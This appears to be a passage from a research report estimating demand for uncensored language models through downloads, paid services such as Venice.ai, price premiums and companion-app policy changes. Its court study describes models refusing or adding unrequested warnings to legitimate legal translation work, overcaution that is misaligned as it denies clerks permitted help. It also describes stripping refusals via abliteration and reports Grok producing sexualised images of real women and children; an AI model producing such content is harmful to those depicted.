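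Pygmalion is the exception, since many people who want a role-play chatbot want it to go along with sexual or violent stories. Some people also chose GPT-J for its lack of safeguards. Lin and colleagues cite reports that it powered WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. But neither model comes close to accounting for the 85 million.

Without the top ten, the average falls to about 8,100 downloads per model. That probably still overstates the average for models people chose because they were uncensored, since 15 of the remaining models had more than a million downloads each. The average in Sokhansanj's data, which came mainly from searching for words like "uncensored", was about 5,500.

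Downloads in that data were very uneven too. The 20 most popular of the 1,303 accounts had 85.8% of the downloads. The remaining accounts hosted 3,961 repositories, with only about 1,500 downloads each. A handful of enthusiasts and a few automated programs could produce that many for a typical uncensored model.

### Compared with ordinary open models

In one comparison, Sokhansanj uses the same kind of download count for uncensored and ordinary models. In September 2025, the thousands of uncensored models in the study had 43.1 million downloads in total, only 12% more than the 38.4 million for a single model with its safeguards intact, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

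Download counts may slightly understate demand for uncensored models relative to ordinary ones, because companies build popular ordinary models into software that downloads them repeatedly, and probably do this less often with uncensored models. The search for "roleplay" will have had the opposite effect by adding some models that nobody had uncensored. These errors would have to be very large to change the overall conclusion.

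The share of all open-model downloads that went to uncensored models would be more useful, but it can't be calculated from the published totals. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025, but that total includes image and speech models and counts at most one download per user per model per day, whereas the 43.1 million includes every repeat download.

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 mainstream language models and give their total downloads up to March 2026 as 2.04 billion in one place and over 3 billion in another. They removed suspicious spikes from the older data and left out most versions modified by other people. The uncensored total as a percentage of either figure would therefore not be very meaningful.

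Repository counts are easier to compare. Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories were about 0.4% of the more than 2 million on the site that day. Their share of language models alone must have been higher, since the 2 million included all other kinds of models.

### More models, or more people who want them?

The number of uncensored models can grow because more people want them or because they have become easier to make. Until late 2025, removing refusals took some knowledge of how language models work internally. Then a developer released a program that automated the job. According to 10a Labs, about 89 new original models appeared each month in the 22 months before the release, and about 338 each month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts that had published at least one rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

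None of this requires any new demand. One account altered models from 72 different families in 79 days, which looks more like working through a list of available models than responding to 72 groups of users. Sokhansanj found that earlier surges in uncensored models followed the release of major open models, and that growth slowed in 2025 when fewer notable ones came out. This also suggests that the number of uncensored models depends heavily on which open models are available to alter.

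The account that publishes the largest number of compressed copies takes public requests, which are some sign of demand. Its request page has about 3,000 discussions in which people ask for specific models, though 10a Labs doesn't report how many of the requests were for uncensored ones.

Applications are better evidence of demand, because a developer has to want an uncensored model enough to build something with it. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 each month by late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, months before the automated program came out, so a surge in new models can't have started the acceleration.

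10a Labs links the increase to easier installation. A popular program for running models at home can now download and start one with a single command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention this program, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models, which the program offers by default, is used in 30% of the applications. Developers seem to have chosen whatever was easiest to install and given little thought to the thousands of alternatives.

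This could mean that many people had long wanted uncensored models but were put off by the trouble of installing them. It could also mean that most developers cared only slightly and wouldn't have bothered if installation had taken an afternoon. Knowing how fast applications built on ordinary open models grew over the same period would help distinguish these explanations. If those applications grew just as fast, the increase would reflect a general enthusiasm for running AI at home.

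### What people build with them

General-purpose chatbots make up 37% of the applications, security tools 16% and document-processing programs another 16%. 10a Labs included any application that uses an uncensored model, has one as its default or merely recommends one. Some of the document programs may therefore have little to do with sensitive content, and their developers may just have wanted a model that wouldn't stop halfway through a file.

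GPT-5 classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning their purpose was hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on having no safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous. Two security professionals read 229 GitHub applications for Lin and colleagues and judged only 14 (6%) to be malicious. All 14 were for erotic role-play or storytelling, and most of the others had benign purposes.

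The studies' results probably differ because they searched differently and defined "malicious" differently. Lin and colleagues looked for the names of uncensored models. 10a Labs also searched for words describing applications, which may have turned up more hacking tools. The human readers' judgments deserve more trust than an unchecked classification, but they cover a smaller and older set. Neither percentage measures how much of the use is harmful. Both studies count a malware generator that nobody runs the same as a popular chatbot, and they miss code that criminals keep private, as competent ones usually do.

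Most of the applications have small followings. GitHub users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval, and well-known AI projects have tens of thousands of stars. The 1,643 applications have about 11,600 stars in total, or roughly seven each. The 109 applications built on one producer's models raise that average. They have 4,264 stars, about 39 each, while the rest average fewer than five. Because stars are public, they probably understate interest in applications that users would be embarrassed to be linked to.

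The models' descriptions suggest a different set of uses. Lin and colleagues found that 44% of the models were advertised for uncensored content in general, 30% for erotic role-play and 21% for sexual content, with many models in more than one category. Only about 4% were advertised for offensive security and 3% for medical subjects. In 10a Labs' GitHub data, by contrast, erotic role-play and storytelling account for under 6% of applications. People who want erotic chat can load a model into an existing program without writing or publishing any code.

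By these descriptions, disputed but legal content makes up more of the supply than help with serious crime. Actual use is much harder to observe because the models run on people's own machines. NPR had only anecdotes about it. For example, people on X said they had made pornography, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives, and a user of a cybercrime forum recommended an uncensoring program to someone who wanted to make scam calls. Experts also described to NPR legitimate uses in security research and police training.

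Some people involved care mainly about who makes the rules. The developer of one uncensoring program complained to NPR about a "very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable". More accurate refusals wouldn't resolve that objection.

### What users give up in quality

Uncensored models are free to download, but removing a model's refusals can make it perform worse. Users who know this and download one anyway are accepting a possible loss of quality in exchange for fewer refusals.

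Young compared several ways of altering models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, a size that many home computers can run. On a test of grade-school mathematics, the results ranged from a gain of 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance, to a loss of 18.8, more than a quarter of the original model's score. Two of the methods lowered the score by less than 0.3 points on average across three models. Careful alteration can therefore leave a model's mathematical ability almost intact, though a method poorly suited to the model can seriously damage it.

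In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured how model safeguards interfere with legitimate work at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Staff there use small models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. Criminal rulings often describe rape and child abuse in detail, and some models refuse to process them or add a warning. Clerks find the warnings distracting and may feel that the model is trying to influence how they see the case.

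The researchers took 100 such passages from public rulings and turned them into 5,200 requests in four languages. Meta's Llama 3.3 refused 6.8% of them, and after abliteration it refused none. The share of answers with a warning fell from 7.9% to 5.1%. The model largely kept its general abilities but scored lower on truthfulness. It also became much more likely to help with harmful requests, which may be a minor concern when translating rulings but would be a serious one in a public chatbot.

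Wuhrmann and colleagues recommend abliteration for this kind of work, but their results also support other solutions. Three of the five models they tested refused hardly any requests even when unaltered, and one of these, Alibaba's Qwen3, added no warnings either. In a smaller test, a one-sentence instruction telling Llama that it was working for the court roughly halved its refusals. A court that needs fewer refusals therefore doesn't necessarily need an uncensored model. It can choose a different ordinary model or tell its current one that the work is for a court.

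Many downloaders may not know how much quality they are giving up. DreamFast, in *Gemma 4 E4B*, compared 23 altered versions of one Google model and found that the most popular, with 796,331 downloads, was among the most damaged and still refused 28% of harmful requests. People who had compared it with the alternatives probably would not have chosen it. Its popularity is better evidence of publicity or automatic downloads than of how much quality people would knowingly give up for fewer refusals.

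### Wide demand or a free hobby

One reading of this evidence is that many people want unrestricted AI and that only some of them appear in the public record. Thousands of volunteers and tens of millions of downloads are a lot for products with almost no advertising. People use these models even though they are less convenient than ChatGPT and usually less capable. Copies also circulate on other sites, and someone can use a model on their laptop for years after a single download. There is also some commercial interest, since Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned its own uncensored model.

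The downloads may instead reflect a hobby that costs nothing to take up. Someone who would pay only a cent for an uncensored model can still download ten, and someone who is merely curious can delete them all the next day. A small number of enthusiasts could account for most of the models and many of the downloads. Companies that host models for developers have also shown little interest in uncensored ones. When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a large service that gives developers access to many companies' models, only one of its 529 models was uncensored. Hosts may be worried about their reputation or the law, but they would probably offer more than one if many developers were asking for them.

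The hobby explanation fits the numbers better, mainly because all the uncensored models together had about as many downloads as one ordinary model that was equally free and easy to get. If refusals were a major reason for choosing an open model, the uncensored versions should have had a much larger share of the downloads. Download counts are little guide to how strongly the enthusiasts feel, though. A few hundred thousand people who use an uncensored model every day would be a small part of the AI market but enough customers for a decent business.

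It's also unclear how much business the large developers lose to these models. OpenAI loses no revenue when a person keeps a ChatGPT subscription for nearly everything and uses an uncensored model for the occasional request that ChatGPT refuses.

Developers of open-weight models lose even fewer users by keeping safeguards, largely because the safeguards are so easy to remove. Most uncensored models are altered versions of models that companies such as Meta and Alibaba trained to refuse some requests. Users who dislike those refusals can switch to an uncensored version from the same model family.

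## Services that charge for unrestricted AI

Although uncensored models are free to download, several companies run them on their own machines and charge for access, usually by the token. A token is a unit of text equal to roughly three-quarters of an English word. Comparing the prices of a model's original and uncensored versions gives a rough idea of how much extra buyers pay to avoid refusals.

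### What Venice.ai sells

Venice.ai is the best documented of these companies. It was founded in 2024 by Erik Voorhees, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and Jesse Proudman, who had sold a cloud company to IBM. Customers can use models from many companies through its app or API. According to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026), Venice stores conversations on the user's device instead of on its own servers and leaves out many of the content filters that competitors use. It keeps some safeguards against illegal activity.

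The creator of a popular family of uncensored models made Venice's own uncensored model from Mistral Small, a general-purpose model. Venice reports a refusal rate of 2.2% for it. 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies of the model on Hugging Face, so anyone with a suitable computer can run it for free instead of paying Venice.

Venice's prices are low. When 10a Labs recorded them, the general uncensored model cost $0.20 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and a role-play model cost $0.50. On 28 September 2026, modelcompare.dev's price tracker, *venice* (2026), listed the same input prices, with output tokens (the text the model writes) at $0.90 and $2.00 per million, respectively. At $0.20, having the general model read a 100,000-word novel costs about three cents.

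Venice has grown quickly. On 1 July 2026 it announced that it had raised $65 million, its first outside funding, at a valuation of $1 billion. SiliconANGLE reports that Venice had about 45 employees, up from roughly 15 a year earlier. It also reports that the company claimed 3.5 million registered users, 1.3 trillion tokens processed a month and a profit in the first quarter. People are clearly paying for Venice, but it's much less clear that they are paying for its lack of refusals.

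### Privacy, choice and cryptocurrency

Much of what Venice sells has safeguards. On 22 November 2026, Venice's *Models* (2026) had 433 entries, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and several versions of Gemini 4. Venice can't edit models that other companies run, so these models presumably refuse much the same requests on Venice as they do elsewhere.

An undated page of Venice's API documentation lists Kimi K2.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the service's most-used models, and none of the three is uncensored. Venice selected these models for marketing and didn't rank them, and people who use the app may choose differently from programmers. Still, Claude Opus 4.7 cost $6 per million input tokens on that page, 30 times the price of Venice's general uncensored model. Customers were paying far more for a capable model with safeguards when they could have had a cheap one that almost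 never refused.

Some customers may have come for privacy. Voorhees argues that surveillance of people's thoughts is becoming the AI industry's defining risk. Proudman says customers want to keep things private such as medical questions, legal issues, job negotiations and relationship advice. Ordinary chatbots will discuss all of these, so someone asking about a divorce may worry less about being refused than about who could read the question later.

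Other people may have registered mainly for Venice's cryptocurrency features. Customers can pay for each request from a digital wallet without opening an account, or lock up Venice's own currency, VVV, to reserve computing capacity.

Consumer subscriptions don't separate these motives either. According to Venice's *Pricing*, the free plan is "private & uncensored" and allows ten text requests a day. The $18 monthly plan adds unlimited text requests, more images and better models, and the $68 plan raises the limits further. Subscribers are therefore paying for volume and features, since uncensored answers are also available on the free plan. The 3.5 million registered users may include many people who tried the free plan only once.

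### The premium for removing refusals

A better test is to compare an uncensored model with the ordinary model it came from. Venice sells several such pairs. The table lists their prices in dollars per million tokens, with input first and output second.

| Base model | Ordinary version | Uncensored version | Premium on input | Premium on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.30 / $1.20 | $0.33 / $1.32 | 10% | 10% |
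| GLM 5.3 Flash | $0.15 / $0.50 | $0.165 / $0.55 | 10% | 10% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | $0.06 / $0.40 | $0.07 / $0.40 | 17% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | $0.12–0.13 / $0.36–0.40 | $0.163 / $0.50 | 25–36% | 25–39% |

Both DeepSeek prices and the price of the uncensored GLM 5.3 Flash come from Venice's price list of 22 November. The other ordinary prices are what Venice charged in September through OpenRouter, the marketplace for developers, according to OpenRouter's *Venice* (2026). The two remaining uncensored prices are also from September and come from modelcompare.dev. Gemma 4 has a price range because Venice sells the ordinary model in two sizes and the uncensored one could be a version of either.

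Comparing prices from different lists can be misleading. Venice's documentation lists Kimi K2.6, an ordinary model, at $0.85 and $4.66, while OpenRouter shows Venice charging $0.75 and $3.50. That difference has nothing to do with refusals, but it is about as large as some of the premiums in the table. The 17% premium for GLM 4.7 Flash amounts to only one cent.

The DeepSeek pair is the most reliable comparison because both prices come from the same list on the same day, although the ordinary version is a later revision of the model. Venice's prices for that later revision can be compared exactly only for cached input, which is text the service has already processed and charges less to read again. One uncensored copy costs about 10% more than the ordinary model for cached input. Another, which runs on hardware designed to protect the data being processed, costs the same as the ordinary model.

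The best estimate of the premium is therefore around 10%, though it is higher for some models. For a customer who sends DeepSeek 10 million tokens a month and gets 2 million back, the ordinary version costs $5.40 and the uncensored one costs $5.94, a difference of 54 cents.

Choosing Venice over another provider can add much more to the price than choosing an uncensored model on Venice. Doubleword, another company that runs open-weight models, lists the ordinary DeepSeek model in its *Models & Pricing* at half Venice's price. That difference is five times the extra amount Venice charges for removing the refusals. But the two companies charge the same price for GLM 5.3 Flash.

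### Sellers that charge more

Some sellers charge a larger premium. Venice also resells models from Abliteration AI, a company that specialises in removing refusals. One of them, Abliterated Large Flash, is based on the same DeepSeek model but costs $1.25 for input and $2.50 for output. The customer in the example above would pay $17.50 a month for it, about three times the price of Venice's own uncensored version.

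Abliteration AI's larger model, which it made from GLM 5.3, costs $3.00 for input and $5.00 for output. Venice charged $1.75 and $5.50 for the ordinary GLM 5.3 in September, so the altered model costs 71% more for input but 9% less for output. Doubleword's *GLM 5.3* lists the ordinary model at $1.40 and $4.40, which would make the altered model 114% more expensive for input and 14% more expensive for output.

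These prices may reflect extra work on the models. The larger one was trained further as well as abliterated, and a careful alteration that preserves a model's abilities is worth more. The prices may also include a margin for both Abliteration AI and Venice. A high list price doesn't mean that many people pay it, particularly when a similar model costs a third as much on the same page.

Role-play models are expensive too. Aion 3.5, a role-play and storytelling system built on GLM models, costs $3.75 and $7.50 on Venice. But it combines several models, and its buyers may be paying for better stories as much as for fewer refusals.

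### Why a small premium is hard to interpret

A 10% premium may understate how much people would pay to avoid refusals, because when sellers compete, prices tend towards the cost of supplying a product. Removing refusals is cheap, and much of the work is now automated. If one company charged double for an uncensored model, another could make its own version and sell it for less.

Suppose it costs $3,000 (an invented figure) to alter a model and check that it still works. Venice adds three cents per million input tokens for DeepSeek, so it would recover this after selling 100 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what it says it processes in a month. Venice may also have continuing costs, because an altered model needs its own computing capacity, and machines that are idle half the time cost more per token. The 10% could easily just cover these costs.

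Demand could therefore be strong even if the premium were zero, because buyers might be willing to pay more but not have to, as with tap water. A large, lasting premium would be more informative, because it would require both buyers who cared a lot and an obstacle that kept other sellers out. The obstacle might be legal risk, damage to a seller's reputation, or a method of removing refusals that others couldn't copy.

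The premium sets some limits on how much individual buyers value the uncensored version. A buyer who knows both prices and chooses the uncensored DeepSeek over the ordinary one values the difference at 10% or more. One who chooses the ordinary version either values it at less than 10% or expects the alteration to have damaged the model. The share of customers choosing each version, which Venice's sales records would show, would therefore be much better evidence of demand than the price. If half of Venice's DeepSeek customers chose the uncensored version, a mild preference for fewer refusals would be common among them, but if only one in fifty did, that preference would be rare even at a service that advertises uncensored AI.

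### How much of the traffic is uncensored

OpenRouter's catalogue is weak evidence that the share is small. In September 2026, only one of the 33 models that Venice offered there was uncensored, although Venice sold several other uncensored models directly. Sokhansanj had also found only one uncensored model among OpenRouter's 529 a year earlier, so their scarcity there was not temporary.

A useful measure of demand would be the share of tokens going to models that someone has altered to remove refusals, with free and paid use counted separately. The number of these models in a catalogue doesn't show how much people use them, since one popular model can have more traffic than a hundred others combined. Role-play traffic wouldn't reliably show demand either, because ordinary models write plenty of fiction and play characters within their developers' rules, while some people use uncensored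 models for security work or document processing.

Venice's total volume at least sets an upper limit on its share of the market. According to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026), the marketplace OpenRouter was routing 137 trillion tokens a week by early September, 20 times its level at the start of the year. If OpenRouter's traffic grew at a steady rate, it was roughly 270 trillion tokens a month around the time Venice reported 1.3 trillion. On that estimate, Venice's total, including Claude and GPT, was about 0.5% of OpenRouter's.

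The seven providers in that article's title, all with roots in cryptocurrency, processed 7.5 times as many tokens in October as in January. OpenRouter grew even faster, and over a shorter period. If customers were leaving mainstream services in large numbers for providers like these seven, we would expect the seven to have grown faster than OpenRouter.

### Unrestricted models for companies

Abliteration AI sells mainly to organisations. Its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers models for security testing, content moderation, AI research, producing training data and defence work. Staff in these fields have legitimate reasons to ask for things that ordinary models often refuse. For example, a moderation team may need thousands of abusive messages to train a program that detects them.

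The company combines these models with a tool that enforces the customer's own rules. The customer writes a policy, and the tool applies it to each request in one of five ways:

- allow it
- refuse it
- rewrite it
- remove sensitive details
- escalate it

It also records the reason for each decision and can send these records to the customer's monitoring system. In the vendor's examples, an authorised security team gets code for testing a known weakness, while an employee who asks for help harassing a coworker gets a refusal. A hospital can have patients' details removed before a request reaches the model.

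Such a product is for buyers who want to set the restrictions themselves. It would make little sense if companies wanted no restrictions. The website is evidence of what the vendor thinks it can sell, not of how many companies have bought it.

Programmers can switch to Abliteration AI easily because it accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use. They need to change little more than an address and a password in their existing software. This also lets a customer keep its main provider and send Abliteration AI only the requests that provider refuses. If the main provider refuses 1% of requests, and those are of average size, it loses at most about 1% of what the customer would have spent.

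### Erotic and criminal services

Some websites built on uncensored models charge subscriptions. Lin and colleagues examined 188 web-based AI applications and found that 52 used such models. One erotic role-play service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. If all 14,000 paid, the service would take in about $280,000 a month, or $3.4 million a year. Its actual revenue must be lower but could still support a small company. Larger companion apps, where erotic chat is part of a continuing relationship with a character, are a separate and probably bigger market.

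The researchers count erotic role-play as a malicious use, along with hacking and writing malware. This makes the criminal market look larger than it is, because much erotic writing is legal, although some of the role-play they found involved the sexual abuse of children.

Criminals who want AI for hacking or fraud can also buy it as a service. An earlier study that Lin and colleagues cite analysed 212 cases and identified just eight language models behind them. Sellers who rely on the same few models can do little to stop others from copying their services. Lin and colleagues found experienced users on underground forums helping newcomers build cheap substitutes for the paid services.

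This limits what sellers can charge, much as free copies limit what Venice can charge for its uncensored model. A fraudster might make thousands of dollars with an AI model and still pay very little for it, so the revenue of criminal services is a poor measure of the harm they do. Mainstream developers don't want these customers, so that revenue also doesn't count as business they lose because of safeguards.

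### What the market is worth to a large developer

Venice's token volume allows a rough estimate of the money involved. The average prices below are invented, and the calculation assumes customers pay per token for all 1.3 trillion tokens a month, ignoring free use and subscriptions.

| Average price per million tokens | Revenue per month | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $0.26 million | $3.1 million |
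| $1 | $1.3 million | $15.6 million |
| $5 | $6.5 million | $78 million |

The top row is the most likely if most customers use cheap open-weight models, and the bottom row would require most of them to use expensive models such as Claude, which still refuse some requests. So the more money Venice makes from usage, the less of it is likely to come from removing refusals. Even $78 million a year would be very little for OpenAI or Anthropic. When Venice resells their models, part of the money goes to them.

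The premium brings in little revenue. If all 1.3 trillion tokens had gone to the uncensored DeepSeek model, the 10% premium would have brought in between $39,000 and $156,000 a month, depending on the mix of input and output. A mainstream developer could lose more than this, because when a customer leaves, it loses the customer's whole payment, not just the premium. But many of Venice's customers may have left mainstream developers because of privacy, and others may still pay for a mainstream subscription.

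These sums could matter more to a small developer. A company with 45 employees can make a profit from customers who would add little to OpenAI's revenue, and investors evidently expect Venice to grow. A developer whose models are not among the best may find it easier to attract buyers by loosening its rules than by catching up on quality.

Having better models gives the leading developers some protection against losing customers to uncensored models. On Venice's November price list, GPT-6.2 Astra costs 24 times as much as the uncensored DeepSeek for input and 30 times as much for output, and customers who choose it also accept its refusals. If an uncensored model matched the best ones at a similarly low price, customers could avoid refusals without giving up quality, and developers that kept their safeguards could lose many more customers.

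## Erotic and companion chat: what happened when providers changed the rules

People choosing between AI services weigh price, quality and privacy as well as refusals. When a provider changes the rules of an existing service, most of the other factors stay the same, so comparing use before and after the change is the closest thing to an experiment in this market.

The best-known rule changes have involved erotic chat, often in companion apps, where a chatbot plays a friend or romantic partner. The companies behind AI Dungeon and Replika tightened their rules. OpenAI promised looser rules for ChatGPT, then dropped the plan. Grok had looser rules than its main rivals until its owner tightened some of them in response to a scandal. None of these companies appears to have published cancellation figures for the months around a change, so the evidence comes mostly from app ratings, press interviews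 and analytics firms' estimates.

### AI Dungeon's filter

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model continues whatever story the player types. The startup Latitude launched it in late 2019, and Utah Business reports that it had over a million players within two months. Players could switch off its "safe mode", and pornographic stories became one of its main attractions.

In early 2021 Latitude, the company behind the game AI Dungeon, learned that some players were publishing stories about the sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI, which supplied the game's language model, changed its content policy to forbid such stories. According to AI Dungeon's help page *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude had to choose between quickly building its own filter and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked ordinary sex and fantasy violence. Latitude built its own and began testing it on 26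 April without telling players.

Latitude's filter blocked a lot of innocent writing, including a mention of an eight-year-old laptop. An automatic system banned some players who had done nothing wrong. In other cases, players were banned for offending text that the model itself had written because its training data contained such material. Latitude also had people read flagged stories, including private ones.

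Players were furious, and three weeks later the game's Google Play rating, once as high as 4.8, was down to 2.6. But players were leaving bad reviews to punish Latitude, so the rating is a better measure of their anger than of how many left. Some said on Twitter that they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to a Wired report in the AI Incident Database, but nobody outside the company could count them.

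A rival called NovelAI, built on an open-weight model, gained more than 6,000 members on its Discord chat server within days, before it had an early version to try. That is less than 1% of AI Dungeon's million players, but many of those players had probably tried the game once and forgotten it. People who sign up for an unfinished product tend to be enthusiasts, so these members may have made up a much larger share of AI Dungeon's paying customers.

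The protest is poor evidence that players wanted the stories OpenAI had banned. One player wrote that almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content, but that it was hard to get invested in a game whose rules would keep expanding. Others objected to false alarms or to strangers reading their private fiction.

In August 2021 Latitude stopped having people read players' stories. It also agreed with OpenAI that Latitude's own models would handle requests flagged by OpenAI's filter, so the player could continue, as Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes. Latitude kept the ban on sexual content involving children. It says that players now rarely have trouble with its filters. If so, poor enforcement, rather than the ban itself, caused most of the damage.

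OpenAI lost some business. Latitude later changed its main AI supplier and stopped depending on any single one, apparently in part because of this dispute. Latitude agreed with the ban but couldn't accept the deadline or the breadth of OpenAI's own filter.

### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Replika gives each user a companion with a name, an appearance and a shared history. In early February 2023, the company stopped these companions from taking part in erotic role-play. By then, some users had been having sexual conversations with the same companion for years.

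According to *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023), Replika had 2 million users, of whom 250,000 paid. For $69.99 a year, subscribers could make the companion their romantic partner and get extras such as voice calls. If all 250,000 paid that price, subscriptions brought in about $17.5 million a year.

Accounts differ on how much of this depended on sex. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, who now runs another chatbot company, told Tong that Replika put more emphasis on sexting once it realised this could increase subscriptions. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the company had never promised users adult content, though it had briefly advertised "NSFW" pictures. Romantic status was a paid feature, so many subscribers had probably paid for something close to what they lost.

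Some users were clearly distressed. Travis Butterworth, who considered himself married to his Replika, called her "a shell of her former self". Others posted many screenshots on Reddit and Facebook of their companions rejecting them, and demanded the old version back. But these accounts come from people upset enough to post or talk to a reporter, and Tong doesn't say how many users cancelled.

The effect would have appeared slowly even in Replika's own cancellation figures. If 250,000 people pay once a year and their renewal dates are evenly spread, about 21,000 subscriptions come up for renewal each month. If every subscriber had decided to leave and none got a refund, the company would still have lost only about 8% of them in the first month.

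Replika partly gave way in late March 2023, restoring erotic role-play for people who had joined before February but not for newcomers. If the company had thought erotic chat was a strong way to win new customers, it had an obvious reason to offer it to them too. It may have held back for legal reasons, since Italy's data protection authority had banned the app in early February over minors' access to sexual content. Kuyda said that neither the ban nor pressure from investors was behind the original change. Either way, Replika gave priority to users who had lost the feature.

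Character.AI, a much larger companion service, had 65 million visits in January 2023. The website that sent it the most visitors catered to a sexual fetish. Tong reported that the company had recently removed pornographic content from its app, though a spokesperson said it had never supported such content. The case shows little about demand without usage figures from before and after the reported removal. Investors still backed Character.AI soon afterward, putting in more than $200 million at a valuation of about $1 billion, according to Tong's source.

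People still attempt sexual or romantic conversations with chatbots that restrict them. The company behind Kuki, a chatbot designed to deflect sexual advances, said that 25% of the more than one billion messages it had received were sexual or romantic. A small number of very persistent users could have sent many of those messages, so the figure doesn't show what share of users wanted this kind of chat.

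### OpenAI's adult mode

In an August 2025 podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was proud that the company hadn't put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. He said some features would "really juice growth or revenue" in the short term but conflict with the company's long-term goals (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). Two months later, he said ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults starting in December.

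Altman evidently thought such features would sell, and he was well placed to judge, since OpenAI can see what its users ask for and don't get. The public evidence was weaker. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, cites a survey of 6,000 regular AI users in which "companionship and therapy" was the most common use, but ChatGPT already provided plenty of both without erotica. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions a counselling service's survey in which nearly one in three American adults reported an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. That share is surprisingly high, and respondents could have meant anything from a few flirtatious messages to a long attachment.

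Nolan also reports an estimate that comes closer to measuring what people buy. The investment firm Ark Invest estimated that adult-focused AI platforms had taken 14.5% of a market once dominated by OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography, up from 1.5% a year earlier. These customers chose specialised services, so the estimate doesn't show how many people would start paying for ChatGPT, or pay more for it, if it offered erotica.

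OpenAI postponed the launch of erotic chat in ChatGPT to early 2026, and on 25 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarises the reasons, most of which came from unnamed sources.

Some of the problems were technical. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and getting them to produce it reliably was harder than expected. When engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality, which the engineers struggled to filter out. Such work adds to what Jan Leike called development taxes, except that here its purpose was to loosen a safeguard. If a model already refuses, keeping the refusals can take less work than removing them.

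OpenAI also needed to keep children out, and its software for estimating users' ages had an error rate of about 10%. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) reports that the rate was above 10% and that OpenAI considered it normal for the industry.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 10 million of them under 18, and the age-checking software is wrong about 10% of each group. It would let in 1 million minors and shut out 9 million adults. OpenAI could make the software more cautious, but that would shut out even more adults, who would have to prove their age some other way. People who want to keep their interest in erotica private may be especially reluctant to do that, so poor age checks reduce sales as well as safety.

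Advisers warned that erotic chats could encourage unhealthy attachments, and one feared that ChatGPT would become a "sexy suicide coach". The feature was also a business risk, because OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Some staff doubted that it fitted the company's mission, and Engadget reports that a senior employee left over it.

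Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". This is the most direct evidence here of what erotica might have been worth to a leading developer, and it suggests a modest sum, but it is second-hand and includes no figure. "Small" may have meant small compared with the revenue OpenAI expected from coding tools, which the company said it wanted to concentrate on. In that case, even a feature that brought in hundreds of millions of dollars could have counted as small.

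A small revenue gain from an adult mode wouldn't necessarily mean that demand for it is weak. Many of the people who would use it presumably already pay for ChatGPT, so they would bring in extra money only if they upgraded to a more expensive plan or would otherwise have left.

OpenAI has not revived the plan. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's restrictions on erotica remained. On 18 August, the company had launched a version for people aged 13 to 17 with tighter limits on sexual and other sensitive content, according to *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026). *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that in October Common Sense Media gave the teenage version that rating after finding failures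 in five areas. While such critics still consider the teenage version unsafe, OpenAI will find it hard to convince them that teenagers can't reach an adult one.

### Grok before and after the scandal

xAI, Grok's developer, went ahead where OpenAI hesitated. In 2025 it gave Grok a sexualised anime companion called Ani. Grok also has a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" one for voice.

In late December 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and children to remove their clothes or put them in sexual poses. Grok made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual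 abuse.

Unlike most erotic chat, these images harmed people outside the conversation. The numbers show how quickly people will use a harmful feature when it is free, takes one sentence to operate and is built into an app they already have open, but not what anyone would have paid for it.

Grok's use rose during the scandal and fell after it:

| Measure | December 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
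|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users (Similarweb) | about 47 million | just over 60 million | – |
| App downloads (Similarweb) | about 11 million | about 16 million | – |
| App downloads (AppMagic) | – | over 20 million | about 8.3 million |
| Worldwide rank by daily app users (Similarweb) | – | 2nd | 5th |

AIgazine reported the December and January figures from Similarweb, an analytics firm, and Social Media Today reported those from AppMagic, another analytics firm. The ranks come from Aaj TV's *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026).

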